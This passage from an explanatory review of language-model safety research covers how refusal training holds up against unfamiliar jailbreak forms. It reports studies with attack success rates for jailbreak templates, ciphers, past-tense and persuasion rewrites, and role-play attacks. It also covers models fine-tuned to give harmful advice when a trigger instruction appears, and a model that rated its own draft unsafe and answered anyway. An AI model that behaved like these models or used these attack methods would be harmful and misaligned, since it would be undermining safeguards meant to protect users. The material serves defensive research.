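Gautam and colleagues' clearest test of held-out wording was on a different problem. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice, with an instruction at the start of each conversation that described the bad behaviour. The models then behaved well without the instruction, but when it was restored they gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 29 to 40 per cent of the time. Output-based consistency training on at most 200 examples, all containing the exact instruction, reduced that rate to almost zero.

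The protection extended to paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction, none of which were in the consistency training. Across three sets of harmful advice, these versions produced misaligned answers at most 4 per cent of the time, though some openly malicious general instructions still produced them more often. Extra training on 200 ordinary instructions removed only part of the problem, so the matching itself evidently helped. This is good evidence of transfer to new wordings, but the researchers had only just taught the models the misaligned behaviour through one narrow trigger, so it may be easier to undo than a weakness in refusal that comes from pretraining.

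Transfer to other kinds of failure was less predictable. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, and harmful answers on ClearHarm rose from 49 to 87 per cent. The model had apparently learned to keep cooperating under pressure. They also tested it on prompts that gave facts about a notorious person and invited it to adopt that persona, where the effect of the training depended on the order of the text. The model's average alignment score (higher is safer) rose from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question and fell from 78 to 48 when they came after.

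### Reasoning before answering

Another remedy is to change the answer a model learns to give, since a model can easily link a stock refusal to superficial cues. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) train models to work through the request before answering, a method they call Safety Reasoning with Guidelines.

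GPT-4o receives a harmful request x together with written guidelines c, which tell it to reason in steps, reflect on its reasoning and score how safe it is. It produces reasoning T and a final refusal y. Wang and colleagues discard examples that ignore the guidelines or don't refuse, then train the smaller model without the guidelines:

$$L(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(T,y\mid x),\qquad (T,y)\sim\pi_{\text{GPT-4o}}(\cdot\mid c,x)$$

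The model therefore has to learn to reason as the guidelines require without receiving them. Users see only the final answer.

The training data contained 5,000 plain harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and four other types. Those four are new-family tests because the training data included no rewritten harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is for the model with ordinary refusal training and counts an attack as successful only if all 64 sampled responses were unsafe.

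| Type of request | Refusal training | Reasoning training | Refusal training, no safe response in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (familiar) | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4% | 5% |
| Pretended cipher | 58% | 0% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 20% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 32% |

Compared with refusal training, reasoning training reduced the average rate on unfamiliar types from 61 to 16 per cent for the smaller model and from 69 to 15 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. If direct training on each type could bring the rate to zero, the transferred share is at least 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.78 for the larger one, which is high for types absent from the training data. Transfer was weakest for persuasion, at 0.52 and 0.47 respectively.

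Training a model to reason was not always enough to make refusal hold. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only to reason in steps answered 30 per cent of the requests in jailbreak templates, about the same as the 31.5 per cent after refusal training. Adding reflection reduced this to 11 per cent, but the model sometimes gave its own draft a safety score of zero and then answered anyway. Requiring it to base the final answer on the score reduced the rate to 4.5 per cent. A model can evidently write that a request is harmful and still answer it, much as other models represented harm internally without refusing.

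### Whether refusal-trained models already know enough

Wang and colleagues take the last column of the table as evidence that refusal-trained models have safety knowledge that they don't reliably use. For persuasive requests, for example, the model's usual answer was harmful 92 per cent of the time, but at least one of 64 random samples was safe for about two-thirds of the requests.

This is a relaxed measure, the reverse of an attacker's, because one safe answer among the 64 is enough. A small tendency to refuse at random would be enough to do well. If a model refused 5 per cent of the time whatever the request, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 independent samples would be

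$$1-0.95^{64}\approx 0.96$$

The test shows that the model can give safe answers, but not that it gives them because it recognizes harm. Sampling harmless requests in the same forms would help settle this. If the model refused those just as often, the refusals would not reflect knowledge of harm. Reasoning training is stronger evidence because it improved the model's usual answer, although GPT-4o's written reasoning may also have taught the model something new.

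### Guidelines as another kind of list

Wang and colleagues also ran the PAIR rewriting attack, which succeeded against the reasoning-trained 8B model on 68 per cent of requests. Most successful attacks invented roles or scenes, so the researchers added a guideline at the time of use that told the model to watch for harm in virtual situations too. The success rate fell to 14 per cent for the reasoning-trained 8B model and from 58 to 4 per cent for the 70B model. The same guideline did not lower the rate for the 8B model with ordinary refusal training.

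One guideline replaced many training examples because the model could apply a general instruction to prompts it had never seen. But the researchers wrote the guideline after studying the attacks, and a different weakness might need another one. Some of the work of listing transformations therefore moved from the training examples to the guidelines. A warning about virtual situations might also make a model refuse harmless fiction, but the researchers did not test this.

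They measured coding, mathematics and tool use instead, where average scores were about 2 to 3 points higher than after refusal training. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the model has to write out its reasoning before every answer, even to harmless requests.

Methods that act on a model's internal activity did even better on the hardest types. Wang and colleagues started from a Llama 3 model that Meta had already safety-trained. Reasoning training reduced its harmful answers to persuasive requests only from 32 to 26 per cent. An existing method that disrupts harmful internal activity reached 4 per cent, and another that trains the model against deliberate disturbances to its internal activity reached 2 per cent.

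In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. They reported that it made OpenAI's reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks and reduced over-refusal. The policies list kinds of content and how to respond to them, not ways of wording a request. The list is long, but an attacker can't make it incomplete just by inventing a new spelling.

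Later results show that deliberative alignment is not sufficient. OpenAI also used it to train gpt-oss-20b, but Han and colleagues found that the model answered 36 per cent of fixed role-play attacks and 94 per cent of adaptive ones before they trained it further. They ran it at its low reasoning setting, so more reasoning might have helped.

Safety training can also combine reasoning with augmentation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, rewrote about 5,000 harmful requests in slang, dialect and persuasive contexts. They trained models to summarise the user's intent, check it against eight categories of harm, and then refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally.

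They report near-zero attack success across 26 attack types, including some outside the trained styles, such as instructions not to use words of refusal. But the examples that guided their rewriting came from SORRY-Bench, which also supplied some of the test attacks, so the tests using those attacks are closer to new-example or new-member tests. Because the method is a combined one, the results also can't show how much of the protection came from reasoning alone.

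### Rewriting the request first

The most direct way to deal with an unusual form is to remove it before deciding whether to refuse. Broomfield and colleagues found that models responded differently to the same harmful request when it was translated or spread over several messages or images. In 2025 they proposed a Structure Rewriting Guardrail, which converts the input to a structure that makes its safety easier to judge. They reported that it significantly improved refusal of harmful inputs without over-refusing harmless ones.

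An experiment by Irpan and colleagues suggests how much a perfect rewriter could achieve. They gave a small Gemma model questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, but replaced its internal activity on each prompt with its activity on the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without the replacement. They consider it impractical to unwrap arbitrary harmful prompts this way, so they tried to train the same effect into the model.

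A real rewriter has to recognise the form and recover the request. If it does so with probability r, the overall refusal rate is roughly

$$ra+(1-r)b$$

where a is the refusal rate for requests in standard form and b is the rate when rewriting fails. Suppose a is 95 per cent and b is 30 per cent. A rewriter that recovers 80 per cent of the requests gives an overall refusal rate of 82 per cent. If a new encoding reduces recovery to 20 per cent, the rate falls to 43 per cent.

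This approach removes the need to pair every form with refusals, but the rewriter must be able to read every form that the main model can read. The gap between capability and safety that Wei and colleagues described would reappear if a small rewriter protected a larger model. An equally capable rewriter would narrow the gap but add roughly one model call to each request.

A rewriter can recognise the form of a request and still change its meaning. It might drop the harmful part, as a loose paraphrase can, or remove the context from a novelist's or historian's question and make it look like a request for instructions. Testing the rewriter therefore requires both harmful and harmless requests in forms not used to develop it, and a separate check of whether each rewrite kept the original meaning.
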